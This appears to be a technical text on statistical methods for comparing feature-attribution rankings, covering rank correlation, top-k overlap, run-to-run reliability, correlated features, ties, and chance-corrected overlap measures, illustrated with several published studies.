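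The same calculation explains why the pair with the most overlap did not stand out in the rank correlations. Gradient attribution and PCA shared about two of their top six features, which corresponds to an expected ρ of 0.06. Rollout and PCA shared few, and one shared feature would correspond to 0.02. The expected ρ of the best and worst pairs then differs by at most about 0.15, although their overlaps differ by about 0.6. On a scale from −1 to 1, all three pairs would look close to zero.

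This does not show that the order outside the heads was random. The expected values are positive at every depth, so if the measured averages were all exactly zero, something would have to offset the shared top features. With identical heads, a ρ of zero requires a tail correlation of about −0.30. With three shared features, the 63 features outside both heads would need a correlation of about −0.14 on average. If the runs were independent, the average of three would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so chance could easily explain an average of exactly zero at one depth, but less easily at all nine.

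The published description is too imprecise to show whether this happened, since "close to zero" could mean an average of 0.05 or 0.10. The runs at the nine depths also use the same data and features, so they provide less evidence than nine independent experiments would. The two findings are consistent with the methods ranking the lower-ranked features in either unrelated or slightly opposed orders.

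### How far the two measures can diverge

Random order gives the typical relationship between overlap and ρ, but the possible range is much wider. Suppose two methods have the same top six features, but one ranks the remaining 66 in the reverse of the other's order. The overlap is 1, yet ρ is 0.229 − 0.770, or −0.54. Reversing the top six as well changes ρ only in the third decimal place.

For the opposite extreme, start with one ranking and produce a second by exchanging the block at ranks 1 to 6 with the block at ranks 7 to 12, keeping the order within each block. The two heads now have no feature in common, so the overlap is 0. Twelve features have moved by six places each, which makes Σd² equal to 12 × 36 = 432, and

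ρ = 1 − 6 × 432 / 373,176 = 0.993

This is the highest correlation that two rankings of 72 features can have if they share none of their top six. An analyst who reported only ρ would describe the methods as almost interchangeable, although their six most important features are all different.

The second example depends heavily on the cut-off. At k = 12 the overlap rises from 0 to 1, because the top twelve then include both blocks. All twelve features are near the top of both lists, so the zero overlap at k = 6 matters only if the user will look at just six features. The first example is less sensitive to the cut-off. The methods disagree about the order of almost all the features, but this doesn't matter to a user interested only in the top six.

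### The head's share of the list

How much a shared head can contribute to the correlation depends on f = k/n, the fraction of features it contains. In a long list, the first term of the decomposition is approximately 3f(1 − f). It peaks at 0.75 when the head is half the list, and falls towards zero as the list grows and k stays fixed. The table shows this for two rankings with identical top sixes in lists of different lengths.

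| Features ranked (n) | Head's share | Expected ρ, random tail | Lowest possible ρ | Standard deviation of ρ, unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 36 | 17% | 0.42 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| 72 | 8% | 0.23 | −0.54 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 3% | 0.09 | −0.83 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.02 | −0.96 | 0.03 |

With 28 features or fewer, two rankings with the same top six must have a positive ρ, however much they disagree about the rest. With more than about 310 features, perfect agreement on the top six raises the expected ρ by less than one standard deviation of ρ between unrelated rankings. A correlation over thousands of pixels or words is therefore practically useless for judging whether two methods agree on the top six.

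The first row of the table is relevant to the age study's second dataset, which had only 18 features and higher rank correlations between rollout and gradient attribution. If the two methods shared five of their top six features and their order was otherwise random, the expected ρ would be 0.50 with 18 features but only 0.19 with 72. Biccari and colleagues report only the Spearman correlations for the smaller dataset, not the overlaps, so its higher values may reflect the shorter list, better agreement between the methods, or both.

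A large shared block can produce the opposite error, a high ρ that gives little information about the features of interest. *A Note about* (2018), a short paper on testing attribution methods with randomised networks, gives an example. In earlier experiments, integrated gradients produced nearly the same pixel ranking, with a Spearman correlation close to 1, even as the experimenters gradually replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones. This seemed to show that the scores depended little on what the network had learned.

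The note attributes the high correlation to the baseline. Each pixel's score is a product that includes the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so a pixel that equals its baseline gets a score of zero from any network. These pixels are all tied at the bottom of both rankings. To isolate the effect, the note takes two random vectors of 784 positive numbers, one for each pixel in a standard image of a handwritten digit, and sets the same positions to zero in both. When half the positions are zero, the Spearman correlation exceeds 0.8, even though the remaining numbers are random.

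The decomposition predicts nearly this result. A shared head containing half of the list gives a correlation of 0.75 when the order within each half is random. The ties remove the random order from the lower half, which raises the correlation to 6/7, or about 0.86. The note recommends computing the correlation only over pixels that differ from the baseline. This removes the shared zeros, so the correlation measures whether the two rankings agree on the pixels that can receive a nonzero score.

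### An example from circuit tracing

A related pattern occurs in *DifFRACT*, in which Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied a diffusion transformer, a network that turns random noise into an image over several steps. They decomposed its internal activity into many small components and built graphs that predict how strongly one component influences another. The model processes image and text in separate streams. Of the 86 graphs they tested, 51 explain a component in the image stream and 35 a component in the text stream.

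For each graph, they selected the 30 components with the greatest predicted influence on the others. They removed each one from the original model in turn and measured how much the other 29 changed. This gave 870 ordered pairs, each with a predicted influence and an actual effect. They calculated Spearman's correlation and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two.

The median Spearman correlation was 0.69 for image graphs and 0.56 for text graphs, while the Pearson medians were almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.76. Mazur and colleagues explain the difference by plotting predicted influence against actual effect. In the text graphs they show, the pairs with the most influence form a tight cluster in which prediction and effect rise together. Among weaker pairs with the same predicted influence, the actual effect can vary by a factor of ten or more. The few strong pairs dominate the Pearson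 correlation because they account for much of the variation in the values. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so the many weaker pairs affect it more.

In the running case, suppose that both methods give the same six features scores between 10 and 11 and the other 66 features scores between 0 and 1, at random within each range. The expected Spearman correlation is again 0.23, while the Pearson correlation is about 0.99. Pearson's correlation is high because the gap between the two groups is much larger than any difference within them, and ranking the scores discards the size of that gap.

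The diffusion results are a less direct example because they compare predictions with measured effects, not two attribution methods, and a milder one because the rank correlations remain clearly positive. The researchers also left out most of the weak components by keeping only the 30 most influential ones in each graph. The graphs came from their own case studies, not from an independent sample. Spearman correlations for individual text graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.73.

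Mazur and colleagues attribute the order among pairs with similar predicted influence to noise. The scatter is consistent with this explanation, but it would look much the same if the weaker effects were perfectly repeatable and the graphs predicted them badly.

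## Testing whether the lower ranks are noise or a different order

The near-zero correlation between rollout and gradient attribution could come from noise in the order of the lower-ranked features or from two stable but different orders. If it comes from noise, a second run of the same method would produce another order, and the correlation gives little information about how the methods differ. If the orders are stable, the methods consistently rank the features differently. To find out which is true, an analyst has to run each method more than once and compare its rankings across runs.

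### Repeating the analysis

Three things can change between runs, and they do not affect every method.

| Change between runs | PCA | Rollout | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | No effect | Changes ranking | Changes ranking |
| Sample of people | Changes ranking | Changes ranking | Changes ranking |
| Background sample | No effect | No effect | Changes ranking |

The analyst can change the sample of people by drawing a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the original data and is drawn from it at random with replacement. The analyst then retrains the models and recomputes all the scores. For PCA, resampling is the only one of the three checks that can measure stability. Repeating PCA on the same table always gives the same ranking, so a perfect self-correlation would not be evidence of stability.

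A method's reliability is the average Spearman correlation between pairs of its own runs. Reliability over all n features can hide a difference between the head and the tail, so it helps to measure it separately for each. The analyst should first fix which features belong to the tail, for example those outside the top k by average rank over all runs, because otherwise the tail would differ slightly from run to run.

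Rank correlation is not very useful for the top six features alone, because Spearman's ρ between two unrelated orders of six features has a standard deviation of 0.45. Counting how often each feature enters the top six across repeated runs is more informative. A feature that enters in 19 of 20 runs clearly belongs there, while one that enters in 11 is borderline.

The scores near the cut-off help explain borderline cases. Suppose the scores of the sixth and seventh features differ by 0.02 on average. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.005 across runs, their order will almost never change. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the seventh feature will overtake the sixth in about a third of runs.

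### How noise limits the correlation between methods

Two noisy rankings cannot correlate strongly with each other, even if the methods agree perfectly apart from the noise. Let T_A(j) be the average rank of feature j over many runs of method A. Its rank in a single run is T_A(j) plus a deviation. In two independent runs, the products of these deviations average out to zero, so only the average ranks contribute to the expected covariance. The reliability of method A is therefore

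r_A = Var(T_A) / [(n² − 1)/12]

where the denominator is the variance of the ranks 1 to n. The same argument applies to one run of method A and an independent run of method B:

expected ρ = ρ_stable × √(r_A × r_B)

Here ρ_stable is the correlation between the two methods' average ranks. It cannot exceed 1, so the correlation one can expect to observe is at most √(r_A × r_B). Statisticians use the term "attenuation" when noise lowers a correlation in this way.

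For example, if two methods each have a reliability of 0.2 and their average ranks correlate at 0.5, the expected correlation between single runs is only 0.10. An analyst might describe this as close to zero and miss a substantial similarity.

One of the ceiling's two assumptions is that the two methods' deviations are independent. This may not hold if both methods explain the same trained model. For example, if one seed produces a model that relies heavily on glucose, both methods may rank glucose higher, which raises their correlation and can take it above the ceiling. Comparing rollout on one seed's model with gradient attribution on another's avoids this problem.

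Second, the runs must vary everything that counts as noise. If they change only the seed, any peculiarity of the dataset will look like part of the stable ranking.

Averaging ranks over runs is a more direct test. The average over M runs has a reliability of Mr/(1 + (M − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single run. In the example above, averaging 20 runs of each method raises the reliabilities from 0.2 to 0.83 and the expected correlation from 0.10 to 0.42. If the correlation stays near zero however many runs are averaged, noise does not explain the low correlation.

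### What the age study's repeated runs indicate

Biccari and colleagues calculated the average Spearman correlation between rankings from different training seeds. For rollout it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.80 across depths, and for gradient attribution it was higher. If the two methods differed only because of seed noise, their rankings would therefore correlate at about 0.65 or more, so seed noise alone does not explain a value near zero. Even if the observed correlation were 0.10, the correlation between the methods' ranks averaged over seeds would be at most about 0.15.

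These reliabilities cover all 72 features, and stable top features alone cannot explain them. If two seeds gave identical top sixes but ordered the other 66 features at random, the expected correlation would be only 0.23. Even with identical top sixes, an overall correlation of 0.65 requires a correlation of about 0.55 among the other 66, and an overall correlation of 0.80 requires 0.74. Much of the order among the lower-ranked features must therefore repeat between seeds.

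The rankings repeat only approximately from one seed to another. At a correlation of 0.65, a feature's rank changes by a root-mean-square of 17 places between seeds, and at 0.80 by 13 places, compared with 29 for unrelated rankings. A feature in the upper part of the list will usually stay there, but its exact rank is unreliable.

The rollout scores have a narrow spread, about 15% around their average. If they roughly followed a normal distribution, neighbouring features in the middle of the list would differ by about 0.7% of the average score, and the sixth and seventh features by about 1.7%. Reliabilities of 0.65 to 0.80 would imply that a feature's score varies by about 8% to 11% between seeds. This is far more than the gaps between neighbours but less than the total spread, so neighbours often change places while the overall order is roughly preserved. It also suggests that chance largely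 determines which feature ranks sixth.

The rollout scores of untrained models are much closer to uniform, but their rankings could still be reliable if the noise is small relative to the spread in scores. A useful control would be to compute rollout rankings for several untrained models, each with different random weights, and correlate them. If these rankings also agreed, part of rollout's reliability would come from the data or the architecture rather than from training.

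Three seeds give only three pairs of runs at each depth, and each run appears in two of the pairs. All the models learned from the same cohort, without resampling, so the rankings might be less stable with different participants. The evidence supports a consistent difference between rollout and gradient attribution in this dataset, but Biccari and colleagues caution that their values do not establish reproducibility in a wider population.

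The low correlations that involve PCA also remain unexplained, because the paper gives no reliability for the PCA ranking. The PCA scores are nearly uniform, so their ranking could plausibly be unstable. If its reliability under resampling were 0.2, the ceiling on its correlation with a rollout ranking of reliability 0.65 would be 0.36. A correlation near zero would then be weaker evidence that the two methods differ.

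### Repeated runs in other studies

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the training seed and the background sample separately. They used four datasets with 8 to 16 features and mostly used Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. They kept the trained model fixed, explained each prediction five times with a new background of 100 records each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

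For a transformer trained on a credit dataset with 45,000 records, the highest-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs, compared with 4.4% and 5.9% for two much smaller datasets. The top three features on the large credit dataset differed in 49% of pairs, and increasing the background to 1,600 records reduced this to 19%. The scores changed little, which suggests that many were close together.

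Hwang and colleagues found that the training seed generally caused more disagreement than the background sample on the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, and less on the two with about 45,000. They could not control all of Kernel SHAP's internal sampling, so some of the disagreement they attributed to the background sample may come from that instead. The age study's 12,744 training records fall between these sizes, so its background sample could matter. Averaging over people should make its whole-cohort ranking steadier than explanations of single predictions, but some noise remains because everyone's scores depend on the same 256 background records.

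A reliable ranking is repeatable, but it can still be wrong for the question if it is based on a summary that represents the data poorly. Hwang and colleagues also tried using cluster centres as the background data, which gave nearly the same explanation on every run. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, however, the top three features differed from those obtained with all the training data as background in 89% of comparisons. With random samples of 100 records as background, they differed in only 6%.

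Disagreement can be much greater when the model changes. In *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), Spieker, Betten and colleagues studied models that predict what a vehicle will do in a driving scene. They kept only models of nearly equal accuracy, 100 boosted-tree models and 32 graph neural networks. In each scene, they ranked 42 features by SHAP score for the boosted-tree models and 45 for the graph neural networks. The title refers to the Rashomon effect, in which many equally accurate models reach their predictions in different ways.

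Spieker and colleagues measured agreement over the complete rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the neural networks. With m rankings and no ties, the average Spearman correlation between pairs is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), or about 0.31 for the tree models and 0.04 for the neural networks. One attribution method can thus produce almost unrelated rankings when applied to equally accurate neural networks. With a reliability of 0.04, a near-zero correlation with any other method would be uninformative.

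Spieker and colleagues report better agreement on which features are most influential, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9. Kappa measures agreement on categories, here "in the top k" and "not in the top k", and corrects for chance. But they compute chance agreement from a uniform distribution, which would set it at 0.5 for two categories. Most of the 42 features lie outside any small top k, so even two random sets of six would agree on the category of 76% of the features and have a kappa of 0.51. The choice of measure may therefore partly explain why the top features appear stable and the complete rankings unstable.

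### Correlated features

Correlated features are one reason equally accurate models rank features differently. Suppose features A and B are almost identical, and a linear model predicts age from 0.7A + 0.3B. A model that uses 0.2A + 0.8B makes nearly the same predictions. Both models fit the training data about equally well, so the random seed may determine which one training produces, and therefore which feature ranks higher.

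Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads turn this observation into a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026). They consider three properties of a feature ranking:

- It is faithful if it reflects the importance that the model in question gives each feature.
- It is stable if retraining the model does not change it.
- It is complete if it ranks every feature, without ties.

The theorem assumes that training can produce two models in which two correlated features, A and B, have opposite orders of importance. A faithful and complete ranking must put A first for one model and B first for the other, so no method can be faithful, complete and stable at once. PCA's ranking stays the same after retraining only because PCA does not use the model, so the ranking is not faithful to any model.

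The argument requires only one pair of models that rank the two features differently, so it does not show how often the order changes. Caraker and colleagues show that the order can change in half of all retrainings when the two features are interchangeable. It changes less often if one feature is consistently more useful. Their more detailed results, such as how unevenly boosted trees divide importance between correlated features, require further assumptions. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model uses it. They verified their proofs with the proof checker Lean, which guarantees that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions describe real models.

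Researchers who surveyed 77 public datasets found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. They consider this a lower bound because the survey had limited statistical power. As a remedy, they average SHAP scores over many models and report a tie when the average difference between two features is small relative to its variation. If the difference has a mean of Δ and a standard deviation of σ across models, they recommend at least 2.71σ²/Δ² models, which is 11 models when Δ = 0.5σ. If the difference is normally distributed, averaging over that minimum number of models puts the pair in the wrong order about 5% of the time. If two features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models can establish an order.

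The age study's filtering could leave pairs of variables with correlations just below 0.85. If such pairs change order between seeds, they lower the reliability of both methods, which the seed-to-seed correlations already reflect. But correlated features can also cause a stable difference between methods, because the methods divide shared importance by different rules.

*MCIR* illustrates this with a score based on how much information a feature adds about the model's output beyond what its most closely related features provide. This amount is divided by the information that the feature and its related features provide together, so an exact duplicate scores zero. If two duplicates together have an importance of 10 and a third, unrelated feature has an importance of 6, a method that splits the shared importance equally gives scores of 5, 5 and 6. A method that counts only unique information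 gives both duplicates zero, so both methods rank the third feature first. A method that assigns all the shared importance to one duplicate gives 10, 0 and 6, and ranks that duplicate first. If each method always favours the same features, more seeds will not make the rankings converge.

*MCIR* most clearly outperforms other methods when the researchers add near-duplicates to the data. Its results on real datasets are mixed. The score also depends on which related features it accounts for, since omitting a relevant one leaves shared information in the score.

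#### Counting overlap by group

A simple way to check whether correlated features explain a disagreement is to group them before comparing the methods. The analyst chooses a correlation threshold, groups features whose correlation exceeds it, and counts how many groups the heads of the two rankings share. In the following example, A1 and A2 form one group, B1 and B2 form another, and every other feature is its own group.

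| | Top six features |
|---|---|
| Method 1 | A1, B1, C, D, E, F |
| Method 2 | A2, B2, C, D, G, H |

The top-k sets share only features C and D, so the feature-level overlap is 0.33. They share four of six groups, so the group-level overlap is 0.67. Both methods rank groups A and B highly, but through different members of each group. A similar comparison works across seeds within one method. If feature rankings are unreliable but group rankings are reliable, most of the instability comes from correlated features trading places.

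Grouping makes some overlap more likely by chance, because a top-k list can match a group through any of its members. A low threshold can also combine features that experts would want to keep apart, so it is best to choose the threshold before seeing the rankings. If a top-k list contains two members of the same group, it represents fewer than k groups, so the analyst has to state the denominator used to calculate overlap.

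Alternatively, one can rank the groups themselves. Rollout scores can be added within a group, but larger groups tend to score higher because each feature contributes about 1 on average, so the ranking has to account for group size. For expected gradients, the signed scores within a group should be added for each person before taking absolute values, so that opposite contributions from related features can cancel.

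### Exact ties

Some rankings contain features with exactly equal scores. Most sorting software still orders these features, often by their column order in the data table. If both methods leave the same features tied, this ordering creates agreement between the rankings that doesn't come from the scores.

Hwang and colleagues encountered many ties in a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, because each explanation gave only ten features a nonzero score and left the other 268 tied at zero. If two such explanations have no nonzero features in common, and those features are scattered randomly across the columns, breaking ties by column order gives a Spearman's correlation of about 0.86, which misleadingly suggests strong agreement. If every tied feature instead receives the average of the tied ranks, the correlation is −0.04.

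Ties can also inflate overlap. If k is 6 and two methods each give only three features a nonzero score, the other three places in each top 6 go to zero-scored features in column order. The two lists may then share three features, an overlap of 0.50, even though neither method gave any of those three a nonzero score.

Spearman's correlation can handle ties by giving tied features their average rank, and Kendall's can handle them with the tie-corrected τ_b. For top-k overlap, one can reduce k to the number of nonzero scores, or break the ties at random many times and average the results. Shuffling the columns and repeating the comparison is a quick test for hidden ties. If the results change, the software was using column order to break ties.

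Exact ties are unlikely in the age study, where all three scores are averages or sums of continuous numbers. Ties are common with methods that set small scores to zero, and in tree models that never use some features.

### Methods that rank only the top features

If the order of the lower-ranked features is mostly noise, it may be better not to estimate it. Chen, Tang and Allen take this approach in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025). Their algorithm, RAMPART, repeatedly draws a small random sample of records and features, trains a model on it and ranks the sampled features. It averages each feature's ranks over all the samples that include it, keeps the better half of the features and repeats the process with those, so the final rounds compare only the leading features.

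Chen and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct top-k order with high probability, given enough samples. The proof requires distinct true ranks within the top k but allows any number of ties below it. It also assumes that, when two features appear in the same sample, the more important one ranks higher more than half the time. Interchangeable features are equally important, so a top k that contains two of them violates the requirement of distinct ranks. Chen and colleagues list strong correlation between features as an unsolved problem.

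One test of the algorithm used artificial data with 500 features, only ten of which affected the outcome. The other 490 had a true importance of zero, so any order among them was noise, and a correlation over all 500 features would have been almost useless for judging a method. With real data, we rarely know which features have no effect. The age study's cross-seed correlations suggest that its lower-ranked features are not all interchangeable, so ignoring their order could hide a real difference between rollout and gradient attribution.

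RAMPART's sampling also changes what the ranking measures. In these experiments each model was trained on only ten features, so a feature often appeared without the others that carry similar information. It could receive a high rank even if a model trained on all the features would hardly use it. The order may be more stable than one from a single model, but it does not show which features matter to the particular model an analyst wants to explain.

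## Choosing k and correcting overlap for chance

Two unrelated rankings can share some top features by chance, and on average they share more as k grows. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many top-k features two random rankings would share on average.

### How much overlap chance produces

If method B ranks the n features at random, each feature in its top k has probability k/n of also being in method A's top k. The expected number of shared features is therefore k²/n, and dividing by k gives an expected overlap of k/n. For the top six of 72 features, the expected number shared is 0.5 and the expected overlap is about 0.08.

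The actual number varies around this average. All possible heads for method B are equally likely, and a head that shares exactly s features with A's consists of s features from A's head and k − s from its tail. Counting these heads gives the hypergeometric distribution:

P(s) = C(k, s) × C(n − k, k − s) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are 156,238,908 ways to choose six features from 72. Of these, 915,200 share exactly three features with a given head, a probability of 0.0059.

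| Shared features (s) | Overlap | Jaccard index | Chance-corrected overlap | Probability of sharing at least s by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.000003 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.000000006 |

In the individual runs that Biccari and colleagues report, rollout and gradient attribution shared two to five features. Chance could plausibly explain two shared features in a single run, but not five. The averages at each depth range from three to about 4.7 shared features, which is six to nine times the chance level.

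Gradient attribution and PCA shared about two features on average over three runs, so the 0.075 in the table does not apply directly. If the runs were independent, the probability of sharing at least six features in total by chance would be 0.0015. If the gradient ranking were the same in all three runs, they would amount to a single comparison and the probability would be 0.075. The PCA ranking does not depend on the seed and the gradient rankings are similar across seeds, so the correct probability is probably closer to 0.075. The evidence that these two methods agree better than chance is therefore weak.

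The top-six lists from rollout and PCA shared few features. Two random top-six lists share no features 58% of the time and at least one 42% of the time, so an overlap of zero or one would be unremarkable. Comparing two top-six lists therefore cannot show that methods agree less than random rankings would.

### Kuncheva's index

The chance-corrected overlap in the table comes from a 2007 paper on feature selection. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, studied a procedure that builds a set of features by adding one at a time. It can choose different features when the training data change, and she wanted to measure how consistent its choices were. Her index divides the number of shared features above chance by the largest possible number above chance:

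(s − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (sn − k²) / (k(n − k))

The index is 1 for identical top-k sets and averages 0 for random ones. It can also be calculated from the overlap by subtracting k/n and dividing the result by 1 − k/n. With 72 features and k = 6, it simplifies to (2s − 1)/11, where s is the number of shared features. The mean overlaps of 0.50 to 0.78 between rollout and gradient attribution become 0.45 to 0.76, so chance accounts for little of their agreement.

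The index is also the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros that mark which features are in each head. This has three useful consequences:

- For unrelated rankings its standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1), whatever the value of k. With 72 features this is 0.12, the same as for Spearman's ρ.
- Comparing the two tails gives the same value as comparing the two heads, because swapping all the ones and zeros leaves the correlation unchanged.
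- The ρ that one would expect from shared top features alone is a fixed multiple of the index. In the running case the multiple is 0.229, so a corrected overlap of 0.45 implies an expected ρ of 0.10.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 measures of agreement between feature sets. They found that uncorrected measures, including plain overlap and the Jaccard index, rise with k even when the features are chosen at random. They proposed a measure that equals Kuncheva's index when all the sets have the same size, and proved that it is a form of Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters. Its chance level is based on the actual size of the top-k sets, unlike that of the kappa in the driving-scene study by Spieker and colleagues.

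Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from research on raters, on which values below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent. Agreement between rollout and gradient attribution is intermediate on this scale at most depths. The boundaries are conventions, however, and do not indicate whether the agreement is good enough for a particular use.

Corrected overlap measures the amount of agreement but not how easily chance could produce it, so it needs to be read together with that probability. In the age study's second dataset, which has 18 features, two random top sixes share two features on average. Sharing four gives a corrected overlap of 0.50, and the probability of sharing at least four by chance is 0.057. With 72 features, sharing two gives a corrected overlap of only 0.27, but the probability of sharing at least two by chance is similar, at 0.075.

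#### Converting to the Jaccard index

Overlap and the Jaccard index are interchangeable for a single pair of heads:

Jaccard = overlap / (2 − overlap)

An overlap of 0.50 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.50/1.50, or 0.33. Some papers, including *MCIR*, report the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the index, or 0.67 here. Papers can therefore report the same three shared features as 0.50, 0.33 or 0.67.

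A mean overlap does not convert exactly to a mean Jaccard index. If two rankings share two of their top six features in one run and four in another, their mean overlap is 0.50, which converts to a Jaccard index of 0.33. The Jaccard indices for the separate runs are 0.20 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.35. Converting each run before averaging avoids this error, but requires the individual results. Kuncheva's index doesn't have this problem, because it is linear in s.

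### How the result changes with k

If two methods have the same top six features but order the other 66 at random, then for k above six their top-k lists share those six and, on average, (k − 6)²/66 others.

| k | Expected shared features | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance | Chance-corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 10.9 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
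| 36 | 19.6 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The raw overlap falls until k is about 21 and then rises. It is 0.55 at both k = 12 and k = 36, but the agreement at k = 36 is almost all due to chance. The corrected overlap falls steadily because each increase in k adds features on which the methods agree only by chance. At k = 24, the corrected overlap is 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so an analyst who looked only at that cut-off might conclude that the rankings were unrelated and miss that the top six features are identical.

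Correcting for chance can also change the apparent trend in published results. Xu (2026), in *Representing Entity Importance in AI Knowledge Systems*, ranked 482 highly rated films by audience rating and by applying PageRank to the links in their Wikipedia articles. PageRank scores a page by the links it receives from other important pages. Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was 0.23. Xu reports how many films the rankings share at four values of k, so we can calculate the corrected overlap.

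| k | Shared films | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance | Chance-corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 34 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The raw overlap more than triples from k = 10 to k = 100, but the corrected overlap barely changes between k = 25 and k = 50 and is lower at k = 100. The one film shared in the top 10 is weak evidence of agreement, since two random top tens would share at least one film about 19% of the time. Xu concludes that ratings and link structure are not interchangeable, and the corrected figures support this.

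### The 2022 disagreement study and later work

The chance level can vary a lot within one paper, as it does in the study by Krishna and colleagues. Besides overlap, they defined three stricter measures of agreement among the top k features. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists, sign agreement only if its score has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both rank and sign match. Signs mattered to 19 of the 25 people they interviewed. The two measures that use signs aren't useful for rollout or PCA, whose scores are never negative.

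On COMPAS, with k = 5 and seven features, two random rankings have an average overlap of 0.71. The overlap can only be 0.60, 0.80 or 1.00, and correcting for chance turns these values into −0.40, 0.30 and 1.00, so an overlap of 0.80 is only slightly better than chance. For news articles, k was 11, a quarter of the average text length. Plain gradients and gradient times input had an overlap of 0.61, or about 0.48 after correction for a text of average length.

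The expected rank agreement with a random ranking is 1/n for every k, because a random ranking puts any given feature at any given rank with probability 1/n. This is 0.14 for COMPAS but 0.05 for the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features. Krishna and colleagues found lower rank agreement on German Credit and suggested that more features allow more possible orderings. The difference in chance levels is one way to make that explanation precise, and it may account for some of the gap between the datasets.

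In Krishna and colleagues' image experiments, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions of an image called superpixels, had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a top-k overlap of 0.95. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. The researchers suggest that the size of the image units may explain the contrast. But the methods also differed between the two comparisons, so the result does not isolate the effect of unit size. The protocol that Sarpong and Commey propose for investigating disagreement starts by checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same feature units.

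For text, *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that agreement between methods generally rises as k approaches the number of words in a sentence. A fixed k therefore makes methods appear to agree better on short sentences. With k = 5, the overlap expected by chance is 0.50 for a sentence of ten words and 0.13 for one of 40. The paper instead sets k from the attribution scores, which reduced disagreement, especially for integrated gradients and gradient times input.

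A follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), warns that a low k can leave out important words, while a high k adds unimportant ones and inflates agreement. It criticises earlier studies, including the one by Krishna and colleagues, for ignoring the effect of k. The criticism is only partly fair, because Krishna and colleagues reported results for several values of k, though they did not compare agreement with chance at each one.

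In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce disagreement by training neural networks both to predict accurately and to produce similar scores from plain gradients and integrated gradients. On a housing dataset, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the training objective, it rose from 56% to 79%. Random rankings agree on 50% of pairs, so the original 56% was only slightly better than chance.

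*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP's top three features for pairs of models that made the same prediction. Across 20 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, at least one of the three features differed in 76.8% of cases, including cases where the other two matched. The models shared none of the three in 8.0% of cases. Two random top-three lists would share no features 11% of the time if there were seven features to rank, and 60% of the time if there were 20. The models thus disagreed often, but probably much less than random rankings would.

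### Ways to fix k

The best choice of k depends on the decision that the ranking will inform. If a laboratory can study only six metabolites further, k should be six. If a report shows clinicians ten variables, k should be ten. When the ranking is for people to read, five to ten is a reasonable default, because Krishna and colleagues' interviewees typically examined that many features. If the aim is to build a smaller model, predictive accuracy can determine k. For example, Kuncheva trained models on growing sets of features and chose the number with the lowest validation error.

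Another option is to set k at a gap in the sorted scores. If six features score between 10 and 11 and the next scores 4, a cut-off at six separates two clearly different groups. The gap should also appear in repeated runs. This approach probably would not work in the age study, where the PCA and rollout scores near the cut-off are too close together.

The dynamic rule for text extends this idea by selecting words that score higher than their neighbours and also exceed a threshold for the whole sentence, such as the average score. Medical variables have no natural order and therefore no neighbours, so only the threshold can be used. Selecting every feature with an above-average score could easily put half of the 72 features in the head, and two random heads of that size have an overlap of 0.50 on average.

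Rules based on scores can also give the two methods heads of different sizes. The expected number of features shared by chance is then the product of the two sizes divided by n. For example, random heads of four and nine features from a list of 72 share 0.5 features on average. The analyst also has to choose a denominator for the overlap, because the smaller head can share all its features while the larger one cannot. The measure by Nogueira and colleagues accepts sets of different sizes.

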